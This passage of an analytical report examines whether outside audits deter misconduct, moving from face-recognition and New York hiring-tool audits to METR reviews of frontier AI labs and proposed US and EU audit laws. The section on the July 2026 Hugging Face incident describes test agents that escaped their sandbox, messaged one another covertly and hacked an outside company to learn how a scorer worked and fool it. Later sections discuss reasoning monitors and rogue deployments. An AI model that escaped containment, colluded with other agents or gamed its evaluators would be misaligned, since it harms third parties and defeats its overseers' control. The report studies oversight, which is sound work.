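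Boeing also planned to cut about 2,500 jobs in its commercial aircraft business because of the slower schedule. It had cut jobs after the crashes and during the pandemic, then hired many people with no manufacturing experience in 2022 when it wanted to speed up production. The NTSB criticised Boeing for never assessing the risk of hiring them. If Boeing assesses that risk the next time it speeds up production, without the FAA asking, that would be better evidence of a new norm than another year of passed inspections.

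## The first audits of AI products: face recognition and hiring tools

Boeing has to let FAA inspectors in, but the researchers who ran one of the best-known early audits of AI products had no legal powers. They tested face recognition software that any developer could use and published what they found. New York City later required audits of AI hiring tools and set fines for not complying. Both cases concern bias in narrow products, which is very different from checking whether a lab's model could cause a catastrophe, but they allow a rough comparison between the threat of publicity and the threat of legal penalties.

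### Three companies named in public

In spring 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested Microsoft, IBM and Face++ software that classifies people in photographs as male or female. Face++ is made by the Chinese company Megvii. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, because existing test sets consisted mostly of photographs of lighter-skinned people.

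The products gave the right answer 88–94% of the time overall, but they were wrong for 21–35% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A customer who saw only the overall figure would not have known about this gap.

The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017, about seven weeks before the New York Times published them with the companies' names. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from two more companies, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

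| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

IBM released a new version about two months after it received the results, in time for the researchers to mention it when they presented their paper. Microsoft and Megvii took about six months. All three companies' overall error rates also fell, so they hadn't simply reduced mistakes about one group by making more about another.

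### Whether being named made the difference

In August 2018, Amazon's and Kairos's products still made about as many mistakes with darker-skinned women as the named companies' products had made before the audit. Kairos certainly knew about the problem, because it had publicly responded to the first audit. Knowing about other companies' bad results therefore doesn't seem to have been enough to make the two companies improve, at least within six months of publication. Johnson found the opposite with workplace fines, where publicity about one company led its neighbours to improve.

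General deterrence may just have been slower here. Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* reports that Kairos released a new algorithm that October and that its chief executive credited the research.

However, five companies are too few to show whether naming them publicly caused the improvements. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might also have improved, from an even worse starting point. The researchers didn't choose these two at random, but picked Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to the police and Kairos because it had engaged with the first audit. The named companies might have been about to release better versions anyway, and the detailed account they received of what was wrong could have helped them as much as the embarrassment did. Researchers could separate these explanations by auditing ten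 companies, sending each its results, and publishing the names of five chosen at random.

Amazon disputed the findings. It told Biometric Update that the researchers hadn't used the latest version of its software, and that its own test of that version had produced no false matches at the confidence level it recommends. But that test measured how well the software matches photographs of the same person, not how well it guesses someone's sex, so the result isn't evidence against the findings.

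### Gains beyond the test

The companies improved on the task the researchers had measured, but it's less clear how much they improved on anything else. The researchers hadn't shared their photographs, but they had described them well enough for a company to build a similar set. IBM built one and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, counting only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. The error rate in the follow-up audit was 17%.

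In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, tested 189 algorithms, including many that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The first audit may not have covered these products, but if the industry had learned its general lesson, it should have done better.

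IBM tried to fix the problem by collecting more varied training photographs from the website Flickr, but the site's users had never agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset. An audit that measures only accuracy would show an improvement and miss the lack of consent.

Microsoft and IBM showed some signs of change. Microsoft set up an AI ethics committee in March 2018 and said it had changed how it tested its face software, and IBM published AI principles in May. New testing routines could be the beginning of a norm, but principles take less effort to adopt, and IBM's didn't prevent the controversy over its use of Flickr photos.

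The largest changes came in June 2020, during the protests over racial justice in the United States. IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon stopped selling its product to the police for at least a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to them until Congress passed a law. The protests were probably the immediate cause, since the companies had known about the errors for about two years. But the audits had given campaigners and politicians figures to cite, and the protesters might have had less to demand without them. More recently, Biometric Update reported that British oversight bodies want clarity about bias in the algorithms that police there use.

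### New York's audit law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* took effect in July 2023 and applies to "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores job applications. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor examine it every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If the tool picks 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination.

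The city's law sets no pass mark, though. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied, while one that fails to publish a required audit faces a penalty of $500 to $1,500 a day.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring.

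### How employers stayed out of it

About two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black could find audit results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). That autumn, for *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a determined job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some don't use these tools, some have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs, and some may be withholding a bad audit result, but an outsider can't tell which employers are in which group. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

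At least a few employers seem to have hidden results. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that contained ratios below 0.8. Only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, yet auditors said many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fell short of that figure.

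For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours on a longer search and had found 44 reports containing 116 audits by November 2024. More than half of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers did publish unflattering figures. But an audit with many ratios is quite likely to include a low one. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. For the 25 reports from 2023, the researchers found only 13 follow-ups from 2024. Some employers without a follow-up may have stopped using the tool, but yearly auditing clearly hadn't become routine.

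Many of the audits were also weak. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, 83% were missing the race or sex of some applicants. A few auditors replaced real scores with randomly generated ones, which can't show how a tool treats people. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked race or sex data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed anyone.

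Other employers avoided the duty by giving up the tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes this reaction, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used the tools for jobs in New York. This is a change in behaviour, and possibly a good one, but it leaves applicants to human recruiters, whose bias nobody has to measure.

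### An enforcer that waited for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work well, because applicants rarely know whether software rejected them, let alone how much weight the employer gave it. In mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement actions.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department checked the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline,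 and 75% of them never reached the department.

New York had an audit law, but the agency enforcing it barely checked the audits. Only the Comptroller's staff, who audited the agency, looked closely. Their role was much like that of the engineers in Gujarat.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, write down its procedures, and interview employers or ask them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. In January 2026 DLA Piper told employers to prepare for stricter enforcement and possibly higher penalties. The firm sells compliance advice, so it has some financial interest in that prediction. Employers who have ignored the law since 2023 may not prepare until they see someone fined.

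### What each threat was worth

The face-software companies could not avoid the audit, because the researchers needed only the access that any developer had. After the first audit, the named companies also had good reason to expect another. The fix greatly improved the audit results and seems to have been fairly cheap, since the companies' statements suggest it consisted largely of more varied training photographs. Because the chance of an audit was also high, the expected-cost model implies that even a moderate loss of reputation or customers would justify the work. But a company the researchers hadn't named could reasonably think its own chance of an audit was low.

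Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a New York employer at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 a day for a single continuing violation. If an employer thought it had a 1% chance of paying that, its expected fine was about $5,500, which may well be less than the price of an audit.

Publishing a bad ratio could help someone sue the employer for discrimination. Wright and colleagues argue that a lawsuit can cost much more than the fine, although the one settlement they cite was for $365,000. Even if a lawsuit cost the same as the fine, an employer would be better off not publishing, because the city was so unlikely to catch it. Employers that obeyed the law therefore bore most of the cost of failing.

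Higher fines alone wouldn't fix that while the chance of detection stays close to zero. The city could require every employer above a certain size to declare whether it uses such tools, and check some of the declarations. Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum acceptable ratio and a public collection of all the reports. Temporarily protecting employers from lawsuits if they publish a bad result and correct it might help too, though it would be hard on the applicants the tool had already rejected.

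### Lessons for labs

Outsiders can test a lab's released models much as Buolamwini and Gebru tested facial analysis software, unless the lab blocks their accounts or its terms of use forbid it. A public ranking would probably get labs to fix a fault quickly if it is easy to measure and cheap to fix. Dangerous capabilities are harder to address this way, because removing them may make a model less useful to paying customers, and a detailed ranking of which models give the most help with biological weapons would help people seeking such weapons. Publicity also does little to improve training and security, which outsiders rarely see.

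New York's problem of not knowing whom its law covers should be smaller for AI labs, because there are so few of them. But a lab could still use its discretion to avoid an audit, for example by deciding that an updated model isn't a new one, or that internal use isn't deployment. Wright and colleagues recommend basing a law's scope on a system's purpose, regardless of how a company says it uses the system. The same approach would make it harder for a lab to avoid an audit through its choice of definitions.

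The hiring law also made the wrong companies responsible for audits. The city chose employers because it has power over them and not over software makers elsewhere. But most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors usually see the model or its training data. Several employers seem to have posted results from the same analysis of tools made by one supplier, HireVue, so a reader couldn't tell how the software had treated any one employer's applicants. Microsoft, by contrast, could correct its face software for all its customers at once. This is consistent with Laufer and colleagues' warning about regulating only the companies that build on a model. Auditors could still check how those companies use the model, but only the lab can change how it trains the next one.

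An employer can stop using a hiring tool for its New York jobs and carry on much as before. A lab could escape an audit law this way only by withholding its models from everyone in the place where the law applies. Withdrawing from a single city would be bearable, but withdrawing from California or the European Union would be very expensive.

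## Outside reviews at the frontier AI labs, 2023 to 2026

Outsiders can examine an unreleased AI model only if the lab lets them, and in 2024 labs rarely did. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models could do if they acted on their own, had examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release in 2023. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracked the labs' safety practices, pointed out that METR seemed to have had no special access since, although many people believed it regularly got early access to new models. The blog found only one recent case of a lab sharing a model with an evaluator before release. Google DeepMind had let the British government's AI Safety Institute test its Gemini models, but only with their safety training in place, and it didn't let the testers retrain them.

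METR said it never meant to claim that it had audited anything. Labs had little reason to prepare for outside reviewers or to fear them.

Outside reviewers then gained more access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations in partnership with developers in 2024 and six in 2025. The reviews also went deeper. For the review of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's answers to a checklist helped METR judge whether METR's results were misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Government institutes in the US and Britain also tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that in a few such projects they received a model's written reasoning and internal documents.

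Later that year METR reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the risk that its models would commit sabotage. METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith, and it warned that its methods wouldn't work against a developer that tried to game the review. In its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), METR announced that it would start to assess whole companies as well as single models.

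### Four levels of assurance

An outside review can range from a few weeks with one model to several years inside a company. Brundage and colleagues therefore defined four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, plus some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; models the lab hasn't disclosed | $300,000–600,000 |
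| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | Problems in anything they didn't sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system or decision, including major training runs as they happen | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
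| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing, backed by surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage assessment among the first audits at AAL-1. Even that level was unusual, because at the end of 2025 most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer, and few looked at how a company made decisions. Brundage and colleagues thought that, with enough investment, AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 and AAL-3 perhaps by early 2027.

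At AAL-1, the auditor relies largely on the lab's own account of how it trains its models, so a careless training run would hardly raise the lab's chance of failing the audit. Under the expected-cost model, even a heavy penalty for failing would then give the lab little reason to train more carefully.

### One review of four labs

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a review by METR in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made one that was hard to shut down.

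The labs couldn't veto the report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they could remove or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Any lab could also withdraw quietly before it had approved the use of its information, so a lab with an unusually bad result could have left without readers knowing it had taken part.

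This review was close to AAL-2 in scope, since it looked at companies instead of single models, but nearer to AAL-1 in how much it depended on what the companies chose to provide.

METR also continued to review Anthropic's risk reports, and these reviews are the clearest examples of a lab responding to criticism. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence from elsewhere, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and wrote a second review to cover the changes.

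Such a revision corrects a lab's account of its risks, which is useful to anyone who relies on that account. It makes the model safer only if somebody at the lab then makes a different decision.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set them hacking exercises, some of which were impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately but found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that communicated this way, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the exercise's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

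OpenAI didn't notice for about a week that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data were safe, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed after some repairs. OpenAI already had software that watched models' reasoning in many training runs, but hadn't turned it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than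 a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI had taken part in METR's review only months before, and METR had published its warning about rogue deployments in May, but OpenAI still didn't monitor these tests in time. This is only one case, but it counts against the idea that a voluntary review makes a lab generally more careful. A typical pre-release evaluation wouldn't have covered the main model involved, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

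### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Three researchers went to OpenAI's offices at the end of July, expecting to stay two days. OpenAI invited them back twice in August. They spent six days there in total and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

For the first two visits, the investigators had records of about 285 agents, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. METR told OpenAI that this set was incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI provided more records, bringing the total to about 1,300 agents. The additional records changed the investigators' account. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent that was organising much of the work.

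The investigators also couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreed scope ended on 13 July, so it excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own network. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

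The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of that model made up about 5% of the attackers. It sometimes described the attackers' behaviour too charitably, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied. OpenAI provided the computing for this analysis free. It would otherwise have cost about $400,000, which is as much as Brundage and colleagues expected an entire AAL-1 audit to cost, so their estimates may be too low for incidents of this size.

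### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also began to require monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever one at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in this kind of training or in tests. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI also set clearer rules about who can stop a run, and expanded training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is impossible.

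These changes affected training and internal testing, where outsiders see least, and OpenAI said they caused significant costs and delays. But the outside investigation probably did little to bring them about. OpenAI attributed the changes to the incident and to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. It had announced the pause before METR published anything, and METR had agreed not to examine the repairs. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that the investigation helped it understand what had happened.

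Two outsiders, from METR and Redwood, also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, and METR reported in October that they had found gaps in it.

### Whether reviewers go easy on labs

METR doesn't accept payment from the labs it reviews, which avoids the main problem with having companies pay their own auditors. It relies on donations, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. But it still needs the labs' permission to see anything important. One reader commented under the METR risk report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

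Critics argue that an investigation does not count as independent if the company under investigation sets the scope and can delete parts of the report. Boeing had no such control over the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of the door plug.

METR has been unusually open about this pressure. In its review of the four labs, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the labs. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR worried that a harsh report might discourage labs from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and it says this worry affected its wording and redactions.

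METR replies that it stands by its conclusions, and that the labs might otherwise have disclosed much less. It also points out that OpenAI handed over more data when asked. The review of Anthropic's evidence shows that METR can criticise a lab it depends on for access, although it still agreed with the lab's conclusion.

Measuring how much METR softened its reports would require a second reviewer with the same access and no need to be invited back. Short and colleagues found that familiarity with a factory made social auditors only slightly more lenient, but dependence on access could have a larger effect. METR mostly admits to leaving things out, so readers can probably trust the problems it reports, but they shouldn't assume that a lab is doing well where METR says nothing.

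### Public grades

Outsiders can grade what a lab publishes even if the lab refuses a review. The Future of Life Institute has a panel of experts do this twice a year. If bad publicity pushed labs to improve, as it seems to have done with makers of face recognition software, the labs' grades should have risen.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
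| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |

Grades fell for four of these eight companies and rose only for Meta. Mistral, which the panel graded for the first time, got an F. The Hugging Face incident doesn't explain OpenAI's lower grade, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Part of the decline could come from changes to the index, which now also covers serious incidents and military use. But these additions are only two of its 37 indicators, so the grades are roughly comparable.

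Meta had published a more detailed safety framework and offered rewards to people who found flaws related to catastrophic risks. Its earlier D grade may have encouraged this, but the institute also notes that several labs were expanding their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Those deadlines seem more likely than the grade to have prompted Meta's framework.

The five companies that answered the institute's survey also had the five highest grades, partly because answering counts towards the grade. Careful organisations may also be more likely to volunteer for scrutiny, as they were with OSHA's voluntary workplace programmes.

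Face recognition companies could improve their results by using better training photographs. Many of the institute's recommendations, such as promising to stop training a model that rivals would go on to match, would require a much bigger sacrifice from a lab. A lab doesn't seem to lose enough customers or staff over a poor grade to justify that sacrifice.

### Rewritten safety frameworks

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute's panel called this moving the goalposts.

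The labs' reason has some merit, because a lab that pauses alone loses business to its rivals and may not make the world much safer. But the labs made the original pledges publicly, and breaking them evidently hurt the labs less than they thought keeping them would.

Some frameworks have also added outside review or widened their coverage. In 2024, according to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic mentioned external audits in its policy only as part of its early thinking about more dangerous models. By 2026, the policy included a commitment to third-party audits but a weaker promise to pause. Google DeepMind's framework now covers models that pursue the wrong goals and models that only its own staff use.

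Outside review can't fully make up for a weaker promise. If a framework no longer requires a lab to pause, the lab can train past its old limit and still pass an audit against the framework. Labs also want to control when reviews happen. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, says that outside assessments complement internal safety work but don't replace it, and that developers may choose the timing and depth of these assessments.

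OpenAI began rewriting its framework after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company had dissolved the team responsible for that framework in July, which it described as streamlining before a possible stock market listing. The new framework could be stricter, but someone with enough authority would still have to apply it.

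### Which changes came from the reviews

| Change | What it affected | When it happened | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI answered METR's checklist on GPT-5 | Public release | During the review | The review |
| OpenAI acted on METR's advice about safety tests for gpt-oss, a model anyone can download | Public release | During the review | The review |
| Anthropic prepared to revise its risk report | Mainly the account of internal use | After METR's criticism | The review |
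| OpenAI paused training and monitored more of it | Training and internal use | After the attack, before METR's report | The attack and Astra's abilities |
| Meta published a fuller framework | Policy on all three | After a poor grade, before legal deadlines | Unclear |
| Four labs weakened their pledges to pause | Training and public release | Despite repeated grading | Competition |

The changes attributable to reviewers were to tests and documents, while the largest changes to training followed an incident. This fits the earlier prediction that audits would improve what auditors can see before they improved training, although incidents evidently change training much faster than audits do.

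None of the changes clearly happened because a lab was expecting a review, though Apollo hoped reviews would have this effect. Such changes may still have happened. If an engineer repeats a test because METR will visit next month, there is little evidence of it outside the lab, and the lab has no reason to announce that it was less careful before.

The labs that volunteered for reviews may also have been the ones already planning to improve. After the attack, OpenAI's business customers and its staff, who could leave for a rival, had their own reasons to worry. Either group could have pushed for better monitoring even if METR had never visited.

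A lab could separate these explanations by choosing half of its training runs at random for outside review and telling the teams in advance. If those teams stopped to investigate strange results more often than the others, before any reviewer arrived, the likely reason would be that they expected a review. Customers, incidents and the lab's general attitude to safety would affect both halves equally.

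## Audit laws and pledges for frontier labs

American labs can still refuse an outside audit. Illinois will require the largest labs to undergo audits starting in 2028, unless Congress overrides the state's law first. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026. Whether the law and the pledges make labs more careful depends partly on what labs would lose by failing an audit.

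### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 7 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the act largely copies the AI laws of California and New York, but that neither of those requires an audit. From 1 January 2028, a lab with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year.

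The auditor checks whether the lab has met the act's main duties, above all to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, such as the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally, but the lab sets its own limits. Because the state can fine a lab for breaking its framework, each precise promise adds to the lab's risk of a fine, and a lab that promises to pause is much more likely to fail the audit than one that promises only to consider it.

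Under the act as the Illinois General Assembly passed it, the lab chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has much the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had. The act doesn't provide for inspections of the auditors or require labs to change auditors after a few years.

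Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of whatever the lab has published. The lab can make them read on its premises and can restrict their note-taking. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff, even though the auditor's report has to assess the "designation and empowerment" of the senior people responsible for safety, and documents alone won't show whether those people have any power.

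The report must also state whether the lab has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the lab must publish a summary and a copy, and send the copy to the state. The lab may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, as long as it justifies the redactions. The act guarantees the Attorney General only the redacted version.

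The Attorney General can seek a fine of up to $1 million the first time a lab violates the act, and up to $3 million each time after that. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to publish the report, making misleading statements about catastrophic risk and breaking the framework. An adverse report is not a listed violation, but it could lead to a fine if it shows that the lab broke its framework. The Attorney General would have to take the lab to court, and the lab has no duty to follow the auditor's recommendations.

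Bad publicity would therefore probably hurt a lab more than the fine. But OSHA wrote its blunt press releases itself, whereas a lab will announce its own failure.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would go further. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with bipartisan support on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The act comes from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), and would create two separate checks.

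| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Which labs | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| Who does it | An independent auditor | An independent verification organisation (IVO) that the Commerce Department has licensed |
| What they judge | Whether the lab follows its framework | Whether the framework and the lab's practices are good enough |
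| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |

The compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, but auditors would have access to staff and systems as well as documents. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a lab couldn't pass by promising very little.

An IVO would have a harder job under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), because it would have to judge whether a lab has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. The IVO would send each report to the government and the lab at the same time, so the lab couldn't negotiate the wording first. The lab would then have 14 days to describe how it will respond to the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether that response is adequate.

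Labs would still choose their IVOs, but an IVO would risk its licence by being lenient. The government would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Officials could also order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, much as engineers re-measured the pollution in Gujarat. But nobody could sue an IVO over a catastrophe unless the IVO had engaged in wilful misconduct.

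The bill sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. As in Illinois, an adverse report wouldn't itself be a violation. A lab could violate the bill by departing from its framework, refusing the IVO access or missing a deadline to respond. The bill sets no fine for rejecting an IVO's recommendation, although the Commerce Department's later rules might add one.

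The strongest threat is an emergency order. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days, which the Secretary could renew. Like Boeing's production cap, an order would restrict the business directly, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the lab met the stated conditions. It could also suspend training, the stage outsiders see least. But most failed audits would not involve such an urgent risk, so the lab would face no threat of a delay.

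The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On audits, a stronger federal law would replace a weaker state one, and state attorneys general could still bring cases under the federal law. But if federal officials enforced it badly, no state could respond by passing anything stricter.

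The bill may never pass. President Trump opposes federal legislation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and may push for a law, but Stanton (2026) expects the White House to be unreceptive (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Unless the bill passes within weeks, it will lapse when this Congress ends, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

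### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump published an agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. The companies promised internal controls on their models, staff with enough power to oversee them, outside audits, and reviews by an independent committee of the board. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump called the deal "morally binding".

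The accord had no deadlines until December. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. It must set minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aims to hold its first board review by then.

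There is no deadline for finishing an audit. The auditors may also be in place a month before the standards are, which would leave them little to audit at first. A company could hire a respected firm on 30 December, give it a narrow task, and still fully keep its promise.

The accord itself sets no penalty for a lab that fails such an audit, though a president who feels cheated might still cause problems for the company. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

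### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large labs to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the law lets companies design their own safety practices while officials check their claims, but California needs a stronger system of outside evaluators for this to work.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with parts of that system. AB 1405 would have AI auditors register with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 would have private bodies certify AI models under state supervision. An early version gave certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. A developer that failed would have lost that protection, which could have cost it far more than a fine if its model did serious damage. But this would have turned the legal shield that Apollo worried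 about into official policy.

The EU AI Act allows larger fines. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can fine a lab that refuses them access. The act's voluntary code of practice also commits labs that sign it to independent outside testing of their riskiest models, unless they search properly and can't find a qualified evaluator.

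These powers are new. The Commission couldn't fine labs until August 2026, and Illinois can't enforce its audit duty for another year. But the EU rules may already affect what labs disclose. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. In California, a class action over the same attack accuses OpenAI of breaking a computer-access law, so a private lawsuit may test a lab's conduct before any audit law does.

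### The penalties compared with revenue

According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, which works out to about $137 million a day.

| Consequence | Size | Share of OpenAI's revenue | Most it would justify spending on the precaution |
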